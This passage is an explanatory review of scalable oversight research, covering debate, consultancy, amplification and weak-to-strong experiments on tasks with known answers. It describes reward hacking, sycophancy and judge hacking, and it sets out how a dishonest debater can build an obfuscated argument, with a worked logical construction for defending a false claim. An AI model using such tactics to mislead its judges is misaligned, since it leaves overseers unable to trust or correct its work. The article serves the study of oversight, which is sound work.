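# Do results on synthetic tasks with known answers predict how AI oversight methods work on fuzzy tasks?

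## What oversight methods are and why they are tested on tasks with known answers

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that do a task better than their supervisors. It is needed because of how developers train language models. A model produces an answer, a person or a second model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the scoring, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. Both methods need a scorer that can tell good work from bad. This becomes harder as models improve, and eventually scorers must reward or reject work they cannot check.

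Training then reinforces whatever scores well, even if the work is poor. In a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) name sycophancy and bragging among the behaviours that scorers tend to reward by mistake. Reward hacking means earning reward through such mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the narrower term judge hacking for cases where a model wins approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right.

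Leike (2023) graphed the problem in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to alignment researchers. As AI progresses, it can attempt harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise. Oversight methods are meant to help people evaluate harder tasks by using AI, and most of them assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, a programmer may overlook a bug in a large code base, but she can confirm the bug quickly once a model has pointed to the line and the input that triggers it. Leike acknowledged exceptions to this assumption in cryptography.

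### Four protocols and one lease

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, evaluates the work of a stronger system. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether she can leave her flat after twelve months without paying a penalty. Clause 9 of her forty-page lease allows her to leave, but she would have to pay two months' rent under a schedule at the back, which clause 9 refers to only by number. The correct answer is therefore no. The tenant is the judge, and the stronger system is a language model that reads leases far better than she can.

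In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, the tenant questions it, and she decides. Experimenters usually assign the answer, so that in half the sessions the consultant argues for the wrong one. In the tenant's case, a consultant assigned the wrong answer would quote clause 9 and leave out the schedule. Consultancy is a baseline for other protocols, and Carro and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, in which the judge hears only from the system whose work she is scoring. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. A capable model will mostly choose the right one, so a judge can do well by believing it, which makes open consultancy a harder baseline to beat.

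In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI players argue for different answers and the judge picks a winner. If one player quotes clause 9, the other has a strong incentive to produce the schedule, and the tenant needs to read only the disputed passage. The method relies on the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Some experiments don't assign the players opposing answers. Kenton and colleagues instead have one player write a solution and the other criticise it, then sample the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so one player can gain only if the other loses.

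Amplification begins by splitting a question into smaller ones, such as what clause 9 permits, which schedule it refers to, and what charges that schedule lists. The tenant can answer each of these with a little help from a model, and she then combines the answers. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with the parts of a harder question in the next round. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that protocols of this kind assume one person can judge every part clearly and correctly, and that some parts of a difficult question may be matters of judgement on which experts differ.

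Weak-to-strong training does without the argument. Suppose the tenant labels a thousand leases "penalty" or "no penalty" and gets many wrong because she overlooks schedules. The developer trains the strong model on her labels, hoping that it knows enough about leases to learn what she was trying to label and ignore her mistakes. It might equally learn to overlook schedules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an experimental version in which a small model takes the tenant's place. The small model learns from the true answers on half of the data and then labels the other half, and a larger model learns from those labels. The researchers compare the larger model with the small one, and also with a model of the larger one's size that learned from the true answers. Leike cautions that people are not small models, so the experiment is an argument by analogy.

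### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

The term "fuzzy task" goes back to Cotra (2021). *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* uses it for a task for which no simple algorithm can supply an adequate training signal. One example is health advice. Cotra suspected that GPT-3, then the leading language model, had learned enough about symptoms and remedies to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, and that nobody knew how to get that advice out of it. Training the Go program AlphaGo Zero posed no such difficulty, even though its moves may be so good that top players could not recognise them as good, because a few lines of code can determine who won a game, and health advice has no equivalent check.

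Leike later arranged tasks along a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute adopted. They define a crisp task as one with clear criteria for success, where people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. They divide fuzzy tasks by how well people can judge them. Some are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which anyone can do even though nobody could write down the rule. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is systematically flawed. This is much worse than noisy judgement, because using many judges averages out noise but doesn't remove an error they share. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether that did not exist.

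The table places six tasks on the spectrum. Go is Cotra's example and the rest follow Bowkis and colleagues.

| Task | What settles whether the result is good | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | The final score | Crisp |
| A mathematical proof | A check of each step | Crisp |
| Code for an experiment | Running it against tests | Crisp |
| Finding a bus in a photograph | A glance | Fuzzy, easy to supervise |
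| A piece of everyday writing | Readers, who are fairly reliable | Fuzzy, easy to supervise |
| The wider implications of a research paper | Expert opinion, which may err in one direction | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise |

The definition is imprecise. Experts agree about buses, so the photograph is fuzzy more in Cotra's sense (no rule generates the answer) than in the later one. Disagreement also varies in degree. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic kept to cases on which people tended to agree, and still put researchers' agreement with its labels at only about 77%.

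Fuzziness also differs from how hard a question is for a particular judge. A property lawyer would call the question about the lease nearly crisp, even though the tenant cannot check the answer at all. Almost every experiment on oversight depends on this distinction between fuzziness and difficulty.

### Why the tests use known answers

To find out whether debate helps the tenant, researchers have to know what the lease actually provides. They call this correct answer the ground truth and score the result against it. But if they have the ground truth, they can train the model on it directly and don't need debate. So researchers have to test oversight methods on tasks whose answers they know, although they need the methods for tasks whose answers they don't know.

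In 2023, Leike listed three requirements for a good test task. It should come from the real world, people should be unable to evaluate it unaided (otherwise they would not need the assistance), and it should have a ground truth. Tasks that meet the first two requirements rarely meet the third. Kenton and colleagues settle for competition-style mathematics and keep the reference answers out of training in every condition except the one they use as an upper bound on performance. They intend the method for quite different work, such as summarizing very long documents or doing open-ended research.

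The common solution is to pair a task that has an answer key with a judge who cannot do the task. In Cotra's version, called sandwiching, the model's ability at a task falls between that of two groups of people, and researchers look for a procedure that lets the less capable group match the judgements of the experts. People who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who know only English might try, with only a dictionary, to train a model to translate into French. In the discussion under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra endorsed a strict reading, on which the experts score the result at the end but none of their data may be used in training. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned the idea into an experimental design that uses tasks at which specialists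 succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems both fail.

In the lease example, a lawyer would grade the tenant's verdicts after the tenant had consulted the model. This design is realistic, but it only works when there is an expert who can grade the answers. Leike objected in 2024 that eventually there will be no better-qualified human left to hire. Researchers can also plant a known flaw in an otherwise ordinary piece of work and see whether the judge finds it. This gives them an answer key without an expert, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

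Experimenters who use a model as the judge, or who want a sharper contrast than lay people provide, have to weaken the judge themselves. They have done this in two ways, and the choice greatly affects what the results mean.

One way is to let only the debaters read the lease, which creates an information gap between them and the tenant. A debater can close much of that gap by quoting the schedule, because the tenant then sees the charge. The other way is to give the tenant the same forty pages and rely on her being worse at following them, which creates a reasoning gap. Quotation adds nothing she did not already have, so the debaters must help her see how the parts of the lease fit together. Carro and colleagues use this distinction to separate their own work from earlier experiments in which the debaters held a text that the judge could not see. They paired a stronger model with weaker ones,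 and with people who were not experts in the subject. Kenton and colleagues also use a reasoning gap. Their judge, working alone, solved about 66% of the mathematics problems, and the model under training began slightly below that and soon overtook it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate experiments have had mixed results, especially when nothing is hidden from the judge. This is a problem because a supervisor of very capable AI could often have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. A success that depends on hiding text from the judge may not help such a supervisor much.

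### What the experiments measure

These experiments often report two figures that are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the ground truth. Policy accuracy is how often the trained model's answer is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict ("policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained). Suppose the model answers 60 out of 100 lease questions correctly, and the tenant judges 80 of the 100 answers correctly. If the model answers 75 correctly after training, but in such dense legal prose that the tenant judges only 70 correctly, the model has improved but the oversight has got worse.

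Something like this happened in an experiment Leike reports, in which a model was trained purely for correctness on grade-school mathematics. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the model's solutions less and less accurately. The reverse is also possible. Carro and colleagues trained no models. They showed finished debates to judges and recorded the verdicts, so their study can show that debate improves judgement, but it contains no evidence on whether a model trained on those verdicts would give better answers.

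In the RLAIF baseline of Kenton and colleagues, where the judge sees a solution but no criticism of it, the reward keeps climbing, but eventually the solutions become less accurate and the judge gets worse at telling right from wrong. The researchers track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy, because a judge can have high accuracy without telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a tenant who accepts every answer about her lease from a model that is right 75% of the time has a judge accuracy of 75%. Her coefficient is 0 by convention, while a perfect judge's is 1. Because the mathematics problems had known answers, the researchers could see the decline and pick the best moment to stop training, whereas on a fuzzy task they would have seen only the rising reward.

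To compare methods, researchers often report the performance gap recovered. This is the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a ground-truth ceiling that a method closes:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

If the baseline scores 60%, a model trained on the true answers (the ceiling) scores 80%, and the method scores 70%, the method has recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 50%, of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the baseline peaked at 72.6%, debate at 74.7% and the ceiling at 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

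The 45% recovery is only about two percentage points because the gap was small, and the researchers themselves call the absolute effect small. They put more weight on debate keeping its accuracy through further training while the baseline lost accuracy. Recovery figures from different kinds of study may also not be comparable, because the baseline differs. In weak-to-strong experiments, the baseline is normally the weak teacher's own score, but here it is the score of the strong model trained by the same weak judge without a critic. Calculating recovery also requires the ground truth, both to score the method and to train the model that sets the ceiling, so nobody can calculate it for the tasks where oversight is most needed.

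Each experiment therefore takes place on a testbed, a particular set of tasks, models, judges and measures. Its external validity is how far its result holds in the settings people care about. The testbeds range from sorting lists of numbers and guessing hidden pixels to reviewing real research, and the artificial ones give the clearest measurements. If debate helps the tenant when the lease is hidden from her, it may or may not help when she can read the lease, or when the question is whether the flat is worth the rent and no lawyer can mark her answer right or wrong.

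## Splitting a problem into parts: algorithmic tasks, book summaries and physics arguments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiment on amplification, which trained a small neural network on five kinds of problem that a short computer program can solve. The network had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times, the length of the shortest path between two points in a graph, the label attached to a group of connected points, the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables, and the sum of a function over every input that fits a pattern. The experiment tested whether a network could learn to solve such problems without ever receiving the correct answer to a whole question.

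### A shuffle, split in half

Suppose eight people change seats every round by a fixed rule. Whoever is in seat 1 moves to seat 4, and the rule also sends 4 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 3, and 3 back to 1. (The other three seats swap among themselves.) Where is the person from seat 1 after 13 rounds? One could trace all 13 moves, but 13 rounds are also six rounds, six more, and one more. If σ stands for the rule and the exponent counts the rounds, the general method is:

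σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) for an even number of rounds, and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))) for an odd number.

| Part of the question | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does seat 1 lead after six rounds? | The learner | Seat 4 |
| Where does seat 4 lead after six rounds? | The learner | Seat 6 |
| Where does seat 6 lead after one round? | The rule itself | Seat 8 |

The answer is seat 8. Each six-round problem can in turn be split into two three-round problems, which take only three look-ups each. The experiment's shuffles had up to 64 positions and ran for up to 63 rounds.

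In amplification as the researchers imagine it, a person chooses the parts and combines the answers. Here a hand-written program did that job. Four processes ran side by side:

1. The program took a question, sent the parts to the learner, combined the replies into an answer and stored a record of each step.
2. A second network learned from these records to imitate the program, so that the researchers would not have to run the program for every question.
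3. The imitator and the learner together answered a stream of new questions.
4. The learner trained on those questions and answers until it could give the final answer directly, without any splitting.

At first the learner's replies were random, but questions about two or three rounds need only look-ups, so the combined system answered them correctly early on and the learner learned those answers. Once the learner was reliable for three rounds, the combined system could answer questions about seven, then 15, 31 and 63.

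The researchers also trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers for comparison. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task. The number of calls would matter a great deal if a person had to do the splitting.

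This success relied on properties that the researchers had built into the tasks. Every question had a correct way to split it, which they wrote into the program. Every part could be checked, because the splitting always ended in look-ups that returned correct answers. Correct answers to the parts always combined into a correct answer to the whole. The researchers also chose the mix of training questions so that the learner would get practice on every kind of part.

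Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks into parts. They argue instead that the combined system needs to be only slightly better than the learner alone to provide something worth learning from, and that human organisations often outperform individuals. Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system, which splits into questions about usefulness, cost and risk. But someone then has to weigh a lower cost against longer waits, and the seat puzzle involves no such decision.

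### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split a natural task, summarising books, into parts. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined ten or so of these summaries and the model summarised the result, repeating this until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two attempts. They could do this without reading the whole book, which took more than twelve hours on average.

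Summaries have no answer key, so the researchers relied on human ratings. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

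The whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated as summaries were combined. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was for her hand in marriage. The training procedure could not easily correct such a mistake at higher levels, where labellers judged each summary against the lower-level summaries the model had received. They therefore treated earlier errors as facts about the book.

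Summarizing a book in parts loses some information even if every step is accurate. Wu and colleagues give the example of a resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. A clue in a mystery novel may look unimportant until the last chapter. Summaries of the parts therefore don't combine exactly into a summary of the whole, and splitting a book by length isn't reliably correct.

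More training on the upper levels did not solve the problem. Models trained on one small branch of the process did about as well as models trained on all of it. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which made the feedback worse on the harder parts of the task.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from splitting. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so the researchers had no model that could read a whole book for comparison. They also thought that letting people and models consult the original text at every level might have reduced the errors, but the same limit ruled that out. The experiment shows that people can supervise book summaries in pieces, but not that this works better than supervising them whole.

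### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The errors in the book summaries were accidents, but in a debate one player may benefit from splitting the problem badly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a series of debates between people about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string behaves. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The problems had known answers, so this was a crisp task with a weak judge.

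Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the researchers required them to state explicit claims. Others used a word in one sense early on and in another sense later, so the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But the researchers found no rule that would stop what they called obfuscated arguments.

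An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer in which only a few steps are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. This doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how someone can defend a false claim F. The defender chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true by the usual convention for "if" statements. Splitting each of the two claims in the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims,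 and a judge who checks one at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of picking a true one.

Such an argument could not have arisen in the 2018 experiment. Suppose a dishonest debater says that the person from seat 1 ends up in seat 3 after 13 rounds. To support this, he must say where that person was after six rounds and after twelve. At least one of his claims will be false. An opponent who can work out 13 rounds can also work out six, and so can point to the mistake immediately.

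Now suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, but his opponent would have to find the factor to say which, and no published method can do that in practical time for a number of this size. The whole question is therefore much easier to answer than its parts. In the seat puzzle, by contrast, every part is a smaller version of the whole, and the researchers' own program did all the splitting, so nobody was trying to mislead.

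Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime number example would fool a real judge, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which had no such giveaway. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their evidence consists of worked examples and not a measured failure rate.

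They concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold up despite a few. Amplification has the same weakness, because a split may include questions the model cannot answer and still look good unless someone inspects every part. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still lists obfuscated arguments as the main way debate training could fail to produce what a full debate would have produced.

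### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply doesn't require the honest player to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol with two AI players, a prover and an estimator. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The players repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. At each stage, the prover's score rises by the size of the estimator's error if she has the direction right and falls by the same amount if she has it wrong.

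In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which is false either. If she picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the claim is true and loses 0.9 in the other case. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can't gain by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

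But a dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a good argument. Suppose all ten claims are true and the conclusion depends on all of them. The estimator again gives each claim 90% and insists that one is false. The honest prover can gain 0.1 by picking any claim, but this is a small reward for exposing an estimator that is completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. For a chain of ten claims that are all necessary, ρ is 10. Their example of a more stable argument concludes that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. Overturning this conclusion would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An estimator who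 denies the conclusion must then be wrong by at least 0.25 about some study, and the honest prover can gain that much.

The difference grows quickly with the depth of the debate, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal rises roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that number is about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

The researchers prove that an honest prover can win if she has a stable argument and can answer every question in it. They also prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing, on average, to a dishonest prover, even if her argument is unstable. So without stability, the protocol rejects some true conclusions but still doesn't reward false ones. The estimator needs extra computation to do this, and the bound in the proof grows exponentially with the number of claims per split, so each split has to be small. A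 July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability.

The solution to the seat puzzle is a delicate argument in this sense, as is a mathematical proof, because one wrong step spoils the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers might check the mathematical parts of an argument while their protocol handles conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. If so, the tidy tasks of 2018 would be a poor test of the protocol, which might do better on some fuzzy questions. But nobody has shown that the fuzzy questions of interest have stable arguments, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors in judgements about the parts may be correlated, which makes the judgements hard to combine.

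Guan and Hou (2026) implemented the protocol with language models in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and a stronger commercial model judged the final claims in place of a person. They trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and the prover to earn the rewards described above.

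Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it had the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Its splits were often incoherent, with subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to progress.

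Guan and Hou conclude that a model may not be able to learn in practice from rewards that favour honesty in theory. They call the failure structural rather than a product of small scale, but their evidence is too thin to show that. Eight billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026, the debates were shallow, and the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments. The prover also barely changed, so the results can't show where successful training would have led. The experiment did show that the theory needs a prover that can split a claim sensibly, a skill the researchers had supplied by hand in 2018.

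### Models that split questions for people

In two experiments from 2026, more capable models did the splitting and people helped with the parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model split each question and proposed answers to the parts, people answered the parts on which its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts.

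On three sets of questions about detecting deception, it didn't rise. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model divided each conversation by topic, when the question was whether the AI in it was being deceptive. People could have answered every part correctly and still missed the deception. The finding is tentative because the researchers used only the least certain tenth of each set, about ten questions.

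Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task is useful even when some parts still require judgement, if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Whether the research tasks they care about meet this condition is an open question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method for tasks that don't split easily. It keeps the task whole and divides the supervision by expertise, so that a specialist who cannot identify the right answer can still rule out a wrong one.

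A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, using a Gemini model to split the problems into parts. The majority answer of three people was correct 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it. The overall figure rose only because people did better on questions that Gemini got right when working alone; on those it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

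This may be partly because the model left people little to do. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the parts before anyone saw them, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop. If it did, splitting the questions made people worse at catching the model's mistakes, the main reason for involving them, and the researchers could not have detected this without an answer key.

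## Debate over hidden image pixels, in 2018 and 2026

Debate requires less of a judge than amplification does. The players pursue one disputed point at a time and the judge rules only on the last one, so nobody has to answer every part of a question. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used complexity theory to argue that a judge of modest ability could supervise far more capable players. They also tested debate on images of handwritten digits, where it did well. A 2026 version of that experiment, with stronger baselines, suggests that debate helped for a different reason than the theory gives.

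### How a limited judge could supervise stronger players

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and give the players unlimited computing power. Working alone, the judge can settle only the problems it can solve. If one AI supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. A critic extends the judge's reach again, because the judge can now accept an answer on the grounds that no objection defeats it. If q is the question, x the answer, y the objection and H the judge's verdict (1 for "accept"), an acceptable answer exists when

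∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that some answer x survives every possible objection y.

Each further reply adds a layer to the formula. If longer questions can have proportionately longer debates, a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE when both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice can't work that out herself, but she can learn the answer by counting the score after two perfect players finish the game.

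Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173. The rules require her to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after ten halvings one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. For the range up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the debate would take 1,000 halvings, while the best counting method the paper cites would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

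Bob can do this only if he can count the primes in each half himself. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates went wrong because the players lacked the equivalent knowledge about their arguments. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to test whether debate works with people.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018 no language model could hold a useful debate, and few AI systems were better than people at anything a debate might be about. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the players an advantage over the judge in information rather than ability. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), an account for general readers, explains that the full image represents more information than a person can take in, and each pixel represents one point in an argument.

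The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels, all from the pen strokes. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge then scored each digit, and the player whose digit scored higher won.

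| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, wrong digit fixed in advance | Honest player's wins, wrong digit not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the dishonest player had to name a digit in advance, the judge compared only the two named digits. Otherwise the judge chose from all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the dishonest player. The judge also chose from all ten when it saw random pixels, so the last column is the closer comparison with that baseline. In that column, the benefit of debate is 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Naming the digit in advance is closer to how Irving and colleagues want debate to work, because the dishonest player can't change its answer later.

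The dishonest player was a strong opponent. A search program chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, and the dishonest side could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. The experiment tested near-perfect play, but it trained no players, so it doesn't show whether training would produce players this strong. Most of the successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule against showing background pixels, which kept the honest player from pointing out a gap where an 8 would have ink.

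OpenAI explains the result by saying that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. This explanation relies on a property of images, not on the layers of objection and reply in the complexity argument. People at OpenAI also played an informal game that came closer to that argument. Two players debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. If one player said that a spot was the cat's green eye, the other might say it was a blade of grass, and would then have to explain why there was no green above or below it. The honest player tended to win, but OpenAI published no figures.

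The digit experiment had no consultancy baseline, so it couldn't show whether the improvement required two opposed players. The 59.4% came from random pixels, and almost any sensible way of choosing pixels might have improved on it.

### The same game with a consultant

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), a research post, makes this comparison. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They also made a "whitened" version of each, which removes the simple statistical differences between classes so that a classifier has to rely on subtler patterns.

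No player had to be honest. In the open consultancy, a single player named a class of its choice and revealed the four cells that made the judge most confident in it. In debate, the first player named the class it could defend best, whether or not it was true. That player and a critic then revealed two cells each, with the critic trying to lower the judge's confidence in the class. The researchers mainly measured policy accuracy, which is how often the first player's class was correct.

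In the main comparison, the researchers trained the judge on random cells and then froze it. A program computed perfect play against it by searching every possible sequence of moves. The researchers could also weaken the players with a quantilizer, which ranks the available moves and picks one at random from the best few. Players get weaker as the quantilizer picks from more moves, and when it picks from all of them, they reveal cells entirely at random.

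At that extreme, the consultant names the class that the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, without trying to find persuasive evidence. The table gives the policy accuracy of this unoptimised consultant, of the strongest consultant, and of debate between the strongest players, who here revealed one cell at a time. It also gives the judge's accuracy on one random set of cells and the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image.

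| Images | Judge, one random set | Unoptimised consultant | Strongest consultant | Debate, strongest players | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
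| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant grew stronger, its policy accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, falling by at most 4 points. At full strength, debate beat consultancy on every set, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

Debate's apparent success is small when measured against an unoptimised consultant. Even when the researchers chose the best strength for two equally strong debaters, debate beat that consultant by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The unoptimised consultant scored 93.5% on the digits. *My personal research agenda version 1*, an earlier post on the same digit game, reported about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy, and concluded that the basic set-up worked. Debate also remained far below the whole-image classifier on most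 sets, although four well-chosen cells would have been enough for the judge to come within about two points of that classifier on every set.

The strong consultant does badly because its search is good enough to find misleading sets of cells. Among the 58,905 sets, a few may make a 4 look exactly like a 9 to the judge. The strong consultant finds them and claims the digit is a 9, which is a small-scale case of judge hacking. The unoptimised consultant averages over the sets, so the misleading ones have little effect. In debate, the critic chooses half the cells, so the first player can rarely assemble a misleading set. The researchers conclude that the critic acts mainly as a regulariser, meaning that it limits how far a player can exploit the judge's errors. This is useful, but it differs from the benefit expected from the complexity argument, which is that hearing objections lets a judge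 settle harder problems.

Debate looks worse than consultancy by judge accuracy. With each method at its best strength, the judge classified more images correctly under consultancy on four of the six sets, and debate's lead on the other two was at most 1.2 points. A stronger critic generally made the first player's answer more reliable but left the judge with a more confusing set of cells. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair to debate, since the critic uses two of only four cells to try to lower the judge's confidence.

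### Judges that learn from the game

The complexity argument assumes a judge whose only weakness is limited computing power. A judge that has seen only random cells has another weakness, because it hasn't learned to account for cells chosen to persuade it. The researchers therefore trained new judges during play. After each game, the judge learned from the true class, and the players then worked out their best moves against the updated judge. Recomputing perfect play after each game would have taken too long, so every method searched 1,296 candidate plays per image.

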